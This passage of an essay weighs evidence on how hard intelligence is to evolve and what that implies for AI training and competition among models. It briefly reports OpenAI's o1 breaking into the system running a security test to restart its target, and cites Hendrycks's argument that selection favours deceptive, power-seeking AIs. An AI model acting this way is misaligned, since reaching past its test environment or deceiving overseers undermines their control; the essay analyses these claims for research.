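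One problem is that all these animals share ancestors. According to the paper, nervous systems evolved only once, so we can't tell whether neurons were almost impossible to evolve. The worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses may also have had some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible. In either case, octopuses and crows would have benefited from the same luck as we did. They also evolved on the same planet, which may be unusually suitable for intelligence.

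Another possibility is that clever animals have the wrong kind of brain for evolving human-level intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods do not easily extend to other tasks. A crow's brain might likewise produce impressive behaviour and still be a poor starting point for anything like a human mind. Crows' success would then be weak evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves.

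Finally, no animal outside the human line has reached human-level intelligence, so convergence can't show how difficult the last stretch is. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities, all of which fit the evidence of convergence from octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, intelligence may be easy to evolve only up to the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or our distant ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain that never evolves on most planets.

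### Carter's argument from timing

When humans evolved may also be evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time evolution took to produce humans with the time the Earth can support life. He then asked how both compare with the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever.

Nobody knows how long intelligent life takes to evolve on average. Carter argued that this time depends on biology, whereas the time a planet stays habitable depends on the physics of its star, so there is no reason to expect the two to be similar. The average is probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer.

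If observers took, on average, much less time to evolve than planets stay habitable, most observers should find themselves on young planets. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so roughly 80% of the Earth's habitable period has already passed. If the average time were much longer than the habitable period, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would often do so late. This fits our situation, so Carter concluded that beings like us are rare.

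Carter supposed that a small number of hard steps caused the delay. A hard step is an evolutionary change that was necessary for humans to exist and that would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The steps must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year once the previous one is complete.

On a planet where a single hard step does happen in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the habitable period. If several steps all happen in time, their dates are like random points scattered over the period and then put in order. A number of points, n, divides the period into n + 1 gaps, which have the same average length. The expected time of step m is therefore:

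expected time of step m = m × habitable period ÷ (n + 1)

With four hard steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the steps fall on average at 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion years at the end. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so four steps fit the timing well.

The formula gives only averages, and other numbers of steps also fit. Among planets where all n steps are completed within the period, the chance that they are completed in the first 80% of it is 0.8^n. This is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. We can therefore rule out hundreds of hard steps, but we can't easily distinguish three from six. The best-fitting number also depends on when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Carter originally assumed a period of 10 billion years, which fits one hard step best.

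The economist Robin Hanson, whose example Shulman and Bostrom quote, showed another limit of the model by imagining people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take anything from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours. Among those who open all five in time, the easy locks still take very little time, but the three hardest each take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour, so it is difficult to tell from the times which of the three is hardest. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take these people about as long. We can therefore infer roughly how many hard steps there were from their timing, but almost nothing about how hard they were.

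Carter's model limits when the hard steps are likely to have happened. If there were four hard steps and the last one was recent, the other three should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those three fell within the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. So if Carter is right, the human lineage probably passed at most one hard step after that split.

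Carter's conclusion also depends on treating very short and very long average times for intelligence to evolve as equally plausible beforehand, and it is much weaker under other assumptions. A 2020 statistical analysis by the astronomer David Kipping, as reported by Centauri Dreams, found that the timing on Earth favours intelligence being rare by odds of only 3 to 2. Those odds would hardly change a moderate prior opinion about how often intelligence evolves.

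### No hard steps, or two or three

Carter found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if evolution could have produced us quickly. Daniel Mills and colleagues suggest a geological reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that we may have arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for each stage.

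Oxygen is their main example. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and reliably reached near-modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. Open fires need about 88%. On these figures, the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history. If so, we arrived late because we could not have lived here earlier, however readily evolution produces creatures like us.

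This is a good answer to Carter's claim that nothing could have caused a delay, but it leaves a coincidence unexplained. Oxygen took about 4 billion years to reach a level humans could breathe, which is most of the time that the Sun will keep Earth habitable. If oxygen usually takes about that long to build up on similar planets, we were not especially lucky. If it usually takes 50 billion years, then the rise of oxygen was a hard step, but a geological rather than a biological one.

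Mills and colleagues accept that such a version of the hard-steps model would survive if the environmental changes were unlikely. They suspect the changes were likely, since some models suggest that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had begun to produce it. They do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they accept that its main candidate steps (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) are spaced fairly evenly, as it predicts.

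Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the environment just as much weight but keeps the hard steps. He notes that photosynthesis appeared perhaps 500 million years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells at least a billion years before the upheavals that led to large animals. He treats these delays as periods in which the next hard step could not have happened.

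The formula is easy to adapt. If the delays add up to D, the steps have only the rest of the habitable period in which to happen, so the last one falls on average at n × (habitable period − D) ÷ (n + 1). Adding the delays back gives:

expected time of the last step = (n × habitable period + D) ÷ (n + 1)

Watson uses a total delay of 1.5 billion years and a habitable period of about 5.7 billion, with humans arriving 80% of the way through, at about 4.56 billion years. The expected arrival times, in billions of years, are:

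| Hard steps | Without delays | With 1.5 billion years of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.80 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

The best fit is four steps without delays and between two and three with them. Watson's preferred candidates for these steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

Two of these three steps, photosynthesis and complex cells, have nothing to do with intelligence. If both were extremely unlikely, technological species would be rare in the universe, but animals might still evolve intelligence quite reliably wherever they existed. Only the human step bears directly on whether evolution favours technological intelligence, and the case for including it is the weakest. Watson includes it because there seems to be no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't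 have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. This assumes that suitable animals existed for most of that time, which fossils give good reason to doubt.

### How a trait can look unique without being improbable

A trait can evolve several times and leave only one surviving example, so the usual candidates for hard steps may not have been as unlikely as biologists often infer from their apparent uniqueness. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists consider unique with 55 that have evolved repeatedly. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old. We would expect this if time has erased the other examples, whereas improbability alone would give no obvious reason for the unique innovations to be so old.

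Mills and colleagues use the amoeba *Paulinella* to show how easily evidence that an innovation evolved more than once could be lost. The ancestors of plants gained photosynthesis by absorbing a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* absorbed a different one about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had existed.

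A trait can also stay unique because of a priority effect, in which the first lineage to take up a way of life prevents later ones from evolving into it. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, 2026) used a mathematical model to study why living things have evolved only two ways of getting energy from light. One uses chlorophyll and gets more energy from each unit of light, but needs large, complicated machinery. The other uses a small protein containing a pigment called retinal, which wastes more light but produces energy faster for its size. In the model, chlorophyll works better in dim light and retinal in bright light, so together they cover the whole range. Any new system would start out inefficient and have to compete with at least one that evolution had refined for billions of years.

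The model explains why a third system would fail, but it doesn't show how often one would otherwise have evolved. Another study by Vermeij fits the general idea that established species normally keep newcomers out. UC Davis reports that of 96 new traits in molluscs, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years and the other 50 over the next 444 million. Smaller bursts followed mass extinctions, when many established species had disappeared. But new traits may also have become rarer because molluscs were running out of useful ones.

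It is less clear that either explanation applies to humans. Human language is the exception in Vermeij's list because it is unique but recent, so there has been little time for other examples to be lost. A priority effect can explain why no second technological species appeared after us, but not why none appeared before. As the example of the isolated continents showed, humans are also so recent that a second technological species would be unlikely to have appeared yet even without a priority effect.

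A priority effect is most likely among our closest relatives. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. If we did, we are partly the reason only one such species exists today. More generally, Shulman and Bostrom point out that if technological species usually prevent rivals from evolving, nearly all of them will be alone on their planets, even where such intelligence evolves easily.

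### Clever animals are recent

Lineweaver argued that octopuses and dolphins have had plenty of time to develop technology but have not done so. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, replies that they have had much less time than it seems. The octopus line is very old, but its early members had shells and probably simple brains like that of the living nautilus. The elaborate brains of modern octopuses seem to have evolved within about the last 100 million years.

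Clever birds and mammals are more recent still. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 0.47, meaning its brain was less than half the size expected for a mammal of its weight. Toothed whales' brains grew about 35 million years ago, and those of dolphins and their close relatives grew again 15 to 20 million years ago, eventually reaching an EQ of 4 to 5. An early relative of elephants had an EQ of about 0.2, and the sustained rise in EQ in that line began about 30 million years ago.

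Mussini uses the same evidence to test the idea that an earlier species built a civilisation whose traces have disappeared. Such a species should have had brainy relatives and ancestors, but fossils show no plausible ones. The brainiest dinosaurs had relative brain sizes like those of ostriches and chickens. The lack of such fossils makes an earlier civilisation of vertebrates very unlikely, although the test works poorly for soft-bodied animals like octopuses, whose brains rarely leave traces.

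Mussini combines the random walk beside a wall with growth in the number of lineages to explain why so many lineages became clever at about the same time. In the earlier example, each lineage had about a 1 in 377 chance of scoring 30 or more after a hundred steps. A hundred lineages would usually produce none that high, while 10,000 would produce about 27. If the number of species has grown exponentially, very clever animals should have become much more common recently, even without a push towards intelligence. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the number has grown that way, because younger rocks preserve more species. The explanation also doesn't cover the upward trend in primates, which looks driven.

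Mussini concludes that humans are probably the first technological species on Earth but unlikely to be the last, partly because our ancestors went from the level of an ape to technology in less than 10 million years, which Mussini considers too quick for a hard step. This reasoning is mistaken, as Hanson's locks show. A step is hard because of the long wait before it happens, and the unlikely event itself can be over quickly.

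A better version of the argument uses timing. If technology is a hard step for clever animals, then on planets where it appears at all, it should be equally likely to appear at any time between when such animals evolve and when the planet can no longer support them. If clever birds and mammals have existed for about 34 million years and the Earth has another billion left, the chance of technology appearing this early is about 3%. If we start counting 100 million years ago, to include octopuses, the chance is 9%. If we count from 34 million years ago but the Earth stays suitable for large animals for only another 200 million years, the chance is about 15%. Our early arrival is therefore modest evidence that the step is not hard. The evidence would be stronger if biologists had not chosen which animals count as clever partly by how much they resemble us.

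### Telling "rare" from "first"

Humans could be alone on Earth because technological species almost never evolve, or because they evolve fairly reliably and we happened to be first. A few observations would help to separate these possibilities:

| Observation | If such species are rare | If humans are merely first |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and methane together in the air of Earth-like planets | Almost never, if photosynthesis is a hard step | Common on planets that are old enough |
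| Signs of technology on other planets | None, or very few | Present on some older planets |
| Earlier clever animals in the fossil record | Could have existed for a very long time without developing technology | Should be recent, with little time to develop it |
| Advanced culture among extinct hominins | Arose once and spread | Arose separately in several populations |

Astronomers may be able to test the first of these within a few decades. Watson expects them to find planets with bacteria but none rich in oxygen, while Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on older planets. Oxygen alone would not prove that a planet has life, because some lifeless planets can produce it. Finding methane as well would be stronger evidence, because the two gases react with each other and seldom last together unless something keeps replacing them.

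Even a galaxy full of oxygen-rich planets would only show that photosynthesis is not a hard step. Animals on those planets might still almost never develop technology. Signs of technology would be much better evidence, because they would come from a separate origin of life, and we could have existed whether or not that life developed technology. The absence of such signs so far is only weak evidence that technology is rare, since astronomers have searched a small part of the sky with a few methods.

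The most useful evidence on Earth may come from extinct humans. Mussini notes that brains grew in parallel in *Homo* populations on different continents, and that Neanderthals made tools with several parts and wore ornaments. If archaeologists could show that Neanderthals had developed advanced culture independently of modern humans, that step would look easy for a large-brained ape that already made tools, though it could still be very hard for a crow or a dolphin.

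## What this implies for AI training

People use the history of intelligence on Earth to support two claims about AI. The first, the feasibility argument, is that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. The second, the optimisation argument, is that strong selection of any kind, including training, tends to produce general and goal-directed systems, whether or not anyone wants them. The feasibility argument requires only that intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck, whereas the optimisation argument requires that selection tends to produce it. The evidence from nature for such a tendency is patchy, since relative brain size rose steadily in a few orders of mammals but not in most.

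### If evolution could, engineers can

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flying machines. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and he thought intelligent animals similarly showed that machines could think. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument with two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long.

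Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could create general intelligence either by finding their own method or by replaying evolution on a computer. For the replay, they estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running those neurons a billion times faster than in life. If each neuron requires 1,000 calculations per simulated second, the total is 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting for intelligence directly, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

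Without replaying evolution, developers have built AI agents that do hours of research work unaided. They trained large networks on human writing, and then on problems whose answers a computer could check. Their success has made the feasibility argument largely unnecessary, and that argument does not help predict what kind of system a training method tends to produce.

### Why optimisation might produce general, goal-directed systems

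Optimisation pressure is any process that keeps variants scoring higher on some criterion, such as natural selection, training or market choice. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training AIs to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that this need not involve feelings, and that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. This is close to agentic capability, the ability to pursue goals over many steps with little supervision.

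*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, traces such behaviour from very simple beginnings. A thermostat keeps a house warm, but if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will run the heater for ever. Digger wasps do a little better, since some eventually change their fixed routine when someone keeps interrupting it. A beaver can perhaps treat a leak in its dam as a problem to solve by whatever means work. Yudkowsky and Soares think selection keeps producing animals like this because general strategies work against more kinds of obstacle.

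They compare two drivers, one who memorises the turns for each journey and one who learns the street map. In a town with 50 destinations, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 journeys to memorise, but perhaps only 100 streets to learn. A new destination adds 100 journeys but only a street or two. If a bridge closes, the first driver must relearn every journey that crosses it, while the second changes one entry on the map.

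The map is a simple world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions. A system that has a world model and can search for good plans can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Training that rewards success on many tasks should therefore favour such systems once memorising becomes too cumbersome.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, predicts that companies will make AIs more driven by pushing them towards bigger problems, such as curing ageing. It cites OpenAI's o1 as an AI that is already somewhat driven. In a 2024 security exercise, o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that managed the test, restarted the computer with an extra command and got the text. This shows that a trained model can work around an obstacle its testers did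 not foresee, but one incident can't show how strongly training tends to produce such behaviour.

Convergent evolution may offer broader evidence. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because water resists both in the same way, so someone who knew nothing about water could infer some of its properties from the resemblance. If distantly related animals repeatedly evolved planning, the reason might likewise be the problems they faced rather than their biology. In that case, AI systems that faced the same problems would be under the same pressure to develop planning.

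Vision is a modest example. Solé and Seoane describe artificial networks trained to recognise objects, in which the activity of some units matched that of neurons in people doing the same task. Both networks and brains detect edges at an early stage, perhaps because edges are the simplest informative feature of natural images. Engineers borrowed the layered design from brains, so the match is not fully independent, but training determined much of what individual units respond to.

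Convergence also depends on the starting point. Sharks and dolphins both descend from animals with backbones, while most invertebrates in the same water look quite different from them. Animals also evolved flexible minds under fairly specific conditions, including a long enough life and experience that was a reliable guide to the future. Whether training has similar effects depends on whether it recreates the conditions that mattered.

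Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a little planning must be useful, or mice would have kept brains as small as a spider's. A mouse's brain must be worth the energy it uses, but it also controls a larger body than a spider's does, and the nutcracker's memory for places shows that selection can improve one mental skill without improving the rest. The size of a mouse's brain is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured planning in particular.

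### How far training resembles evolution

Some critics think evolution is too unlike AI training to be any guide. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which abilities grew enormously with little biological change.

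Pope explains that history by arguing that evolution wasted nearly everything animals learned. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. In most species, Pope argues, what an animal learns dies with it. Human culture preserved some of what people learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, that would be more than 100,000 updates for every step of selection. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result.

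The numbers are rough, since an update to a brain and a change in a population's genes are different kinds of unit. Other animals also have traditions, so they never lost everything they learned. Still, the general point is convincing, and it makes human history a poor reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities.

Pope goes further and concludes that there is no reason to cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether pressure to do many tasks favours general solutions. Pope's account may even support the idea that it does, because it attributes the breadth of human abilities to the ever wider range of "training data" that culture provides, and developers now train models on much of the same material.

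Comparing evolution and training feature by feature is more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy. The comparison here is with the training of a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does.

| Feature | Natural selection | Training a large language model |
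|---|---|---|
| What earns success | Leaving offspring | Predicting text, then doing chosen tasks well |
| Who pays for computation | The animal, in food and time | The developer, in money |
| Range of tasks | Those in one way of life | Almost anything people write about |
| Search method | Random mutations, which spread or disappear | Calculated changes to the weights |
| What passes to the next version | Genes, and traditions in some species | Any weights the developer chooses to keep |

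Natural selection seldom acts directly on intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of its power goes to other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and that intelligence is less useful where animals die young. Engineers can score candidates on intelligence directly and arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that the next improvement stays within reach. The patchy record of intelligence in nature is therefore only weak evidence that training will fail to produce general intelligence.

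In this respect, training is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning, and the flies improved within about 15 generations, so the wild population must have had a capacity for better learning that natural selection was not favouring. But breeding for one trait does not guarantee improvement in another. Guppies bred for larger brains learned better but were no more likely to discover the most efficient strategy when the rewarded option kept switching.

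The earlier model of an animal that makes 100 choices in its life suggests that who supplies the resources for a learner's brain makes only a small difference. In that model, an inherited rule did better than learning if it held in more than 81% of generations. If someone else supplied the resources for the learner's brain, that threshold would rise only to 86%.

In this example, removing the mistakes an animal makes while learning would favour learning more than removing the burden of its brain tissue would. An AI model can make its early mistakes in training, before anyone relies on it. An animal that could practise in the same way would get 95% of its choices right, so an inherited rule would have to hold in more than 95% of generations to beat it.

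Developers still have to pay for computing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Such costs give buyers a reason to prefer smaller, more specialised models when those are good enough.

The difference in search method between evolution and AI training mostly affects speed. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights together. Mutations are random, and in a network with a million weights, a small random change typically affects the error about a thousandth as much as an equally large step in the best direction. Half the time it makes the error worse. But a large population with small mutations also moves, on average, in a direction that improves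 its score, so both methods can find a general solution if a smooth path leads to it.

Storage limits may matter more for generality. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so a large brain has to set most of them through growth and learning. Training, however, sets a model's weights directly and could fill many of them with memorised answers, which weakens the argument that optimisation must lead to general solutions.

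Developers counteract this, mostly unintentionally, by training on more text than a model can memorise. Meta trained the smallest of its original Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or roughly 1,900 for each of the model's 8 billion weights. Such a model can reduce its errors further only by finding patterns that apply to many texts, although these patterns need not form a single general method.

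### Chess engines

Strong optimisation need not produce general intelligence when the task is narrow, as the chess program Stockfish shows. Since 2013, volunteers have improved Stockfish by a process much like selection. They test each proposed change by running thousands of games between the changed version and the current one, and they generally keep the change only if the new version does better. Stockfish is now far stronger than any human player, but it can't do anything except play chess.

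AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, came closer to generality. It used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, playing against itself in each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each trained player was a specialist.

Chess engines also show that a system can be goal-directed without being general. A good engine looks many moves ahead, finds ways around its opponent's defences and steers reliably towards winning. It wants to win in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but only at chess. Their argument about drivers and maps does not imply that such an engine will become general, because a specialised solution is enough for one game. The pressure towards generality must come from the variety of tasks rather than from stronger optimisation on one task.

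### Borrowed generality

Large language models train on a great variety of material, and they can write programs, translate and explain physics. But it is hard to count them as another origin of general intelligence, alongside mammals and birds, because they learned from human writing, which already contains the explanations, plans and methods of a species with general intelligence. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, makes the related point that current AIs train on human text and artificial challenges instead of facing the problems of hunter-gatherers.

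Language models inherit much of their generality from humans through text, much as all bats inherited flight from one ancestor through genes. Developers also use overlapping data and similar network designs, so the models are not independent of one another. A hundred general-purpose models are therefore closer to one trial than to a hundred, and even that trial started with the results of human evolution and culture.

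Powell's test for convergence gives the same result. Under this test, the more specific inherited machinery is to a trait, the more it counts against independence. Training data contain huge numbers of worked solutions to algebra problems, which are very specific to reasoning.

Training on problems with checkable answers makes a model's abilities somewhat more independent of human examples, because the model can find solutions that no person has written down. However, this training usually starts from a model already trained on human text. AlphaZero learned without human games, so its skill developed much more independently, but that skill was narrow.

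Whether language models get their generality from human text matters little for predicting what developers' models will be like, because developers have plenty of that text and good reason to use it. But it matters a great deal for the claim that strong optimisation produces general intelligence wherever it occurs, because we can't learn from language models what would have happened without human examples.

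### Evolving agents without data

A better test would start without human data and see what evolves. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes such an experiment. Its agents live on a grid of up to about a million squares and must gather water, energy and "biomass", a material they need to reproduce. Each agent is controlled by its own small neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The researchers gave the agents no goal or reward. An agent with enough resources makes a copy of itself with small random changes. It dies if it goes without resources for too long or gets too old, and other agents can kill it.

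In one world, a beach separates dry land from the sea. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back to water and died, leaving their biomass behind. In one run, where the agents had no compass, this gradually moved nearly all the biomass onto land, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run, the agents had a compass, and after about 150,000 steps some had evolved to travel inland, collect the biomass and return to the sea. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full 2 million steps.

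Agents with a compass evolved these journeys in every run on grids of at least 256 by 256 squares, but less consistently on smaller grids, where populations were more likely to die out. A larger world supports more agents, which gives useful mutations more chances to appear and makes early bad luck less likely to wipe out the population. When the researchers let agents see nearby squares, the agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, and about 75% of their attacks killed another agent.

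These results show that selection can produce useful and fairly complicated behaviour without a stated goal or human examples, but not that it can produce general intelligence or even flexible learning. The agents have no memory, and their networks don't change during their lives, so they can't learn from experience. Their journeys also seem to depend on simple rules. Agents with a compass evolved journeys in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. Around a lake, where no such rule works, they evolved journeys in only two of four runs.

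The researchers also chose the agents' sensors, possible actions and network design, so the agents did not begin from nothing. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, told the Kempner Institute that he would like to know what it would take for a virtual octopus or bird to evolve. He doesn't yet know whether this would need a huge world or just a well-designed one (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*). Agents that had memory and could learn during their lives would be a better test of the optimisation argument.

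### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of that environment. This supports one step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the link between general ability and a world model.

Their environment has a limited number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability, *p*. A goal can consist of up to *n* smaller goals in sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of achieving any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate every *p* just from the agent's choices, with an error of no more than:

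√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Goals in sequence (*n*) | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent that can handle very long sequences must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose a sticking door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot can aim for either more than 60 openings in 100 pushes or at most 60. A competent robot will choose more than 60. If the dividing line moves to 80, it will choose at most 80. An observer can estimate how often the door opens from the point at which the robot's choice switches, without examining the robot's insides.

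Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions of the proof. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, which became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The result depends on long sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next step without knowing the probabilities, because it only has to choose the action most likely to work, and that choice doesn't reveal how likely success is. The main proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

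The theorem assumes a capable agent and proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. It does not show that training produces general agents. Training could still produce a system that handles common tasks by memorised rules and fails at the rest, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that system. Even for a capable agent, the theorem does not prove that the agent uses this information to plan.

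"General" here means able to achieve many goals in one environment. An agent that could bring about any legal sequence of positions on a chessboard might be general in this sense and still be useless for anything but chess. General intelligence is a stronger condition because it requires success on different kinds of problems, including new ones.

One detail of the proof does help the optimisation argument. An agent that succeeds at a fairly small set of simple goals has enough knowledge, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a limited range of tasks could therefore give a system most of what it needs for tasks it has never seen. They also suggest that the theorem could explain how advanced mental abilities evolved without special pressures such as a complicated social life. That second suggestion assumes that ordinary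 life demanded competence at a suitable range of multi-step goals, which may never have been true for a cactus bee that feeds from one kind of flower.

### One factor, many gaps

How current models perform is more direct evidence of what training produces. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests. As with people, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single factor accounted for much of the variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as size increased.

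The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 with newer models and harder tests. It also found a second, weaker factor, which separated models good at long practical tasks from those better with images and mathematics. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it.

A common factor in test scores across models is weaker evidence of generality than it sounds, for the same reason that a g factor in monkeys is. Suppose a model had separate parts for algebra and French, and each new release was trained on twice as much data for each subject as the last. Scores in the two subjects would rise together from one release to the next, even though no part of the model served both.

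A better test is to train a model on one skill and see whether another improves. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found that adding computer code to a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8%. This suggests that the two skills rely on some of the same mechanisms, but with an improvement of that size they could still be largely separate.

Models' abilities are also very uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" because they can match experts on hard tasks but fail at tasks most people find easy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this unevenness in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing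 the code that runs finished models for users.

Writing that code may simply be harder, so this gap doesn't show that the agents lack general intelligence. Even a general-purpose engineer would succeed more often at some jobs than at others. Failures on tasks that people find easy are stronger evidence, because difficulty is less likely to explain them. They suggest that the agents rely partly on skills that depend on what they practised, and that shared machinery doesn't yet make up for gaps in practice.

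OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are more relevant to agentic capability. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. But developers train coding agents specifically for long tasks, so this is good evidence that training can produce agentic capability when developers aim for it, and much weaker evidence that training would produce it when they don't.

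## What this implies for competition among AI systems

Training is only one source of optimisation pressure on AI. Once developers release a model, other people decide whether to use it, copy it or build on it, so some models spread and others disappear. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this competition amounts to natural selection and will favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

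The debate often groups together generality, agency and selfishness, which can occur separately. A language model that only answers questions may be fairly general but have little agentic capability. A chess engine pursues a goal over many moves but isn't general. A computer virus is "selfish" in the biological sense, since it spreads at other people's expense, but it is usually neither general nor agentic. Competition could favour any one of these traits without favouring the others.

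### Whether AI systems evolve by selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar conditions to whole trained models. A new model can inherit its weights, design or training data from an older one. Developers create variation when they change a model's design or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They then build on the models that do well and abandon the rest.

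In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced such lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One family began with an IBM language model that had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

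Models from the same family resembled one another, as expected if models inherit traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and offspring. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and offspring, because each sibling would drift from the parent in its own direction. Developers therefore seem to make similar changes to many models. The comparison used descriptive labels, such as a model's licence and languages, so the pattern may not hold for behaviour.

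Changes of this kind can cancel out selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that evolution doesn't depend on biology, separates the two effects:

change in a trait's average = (Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)) ÷ average *w*

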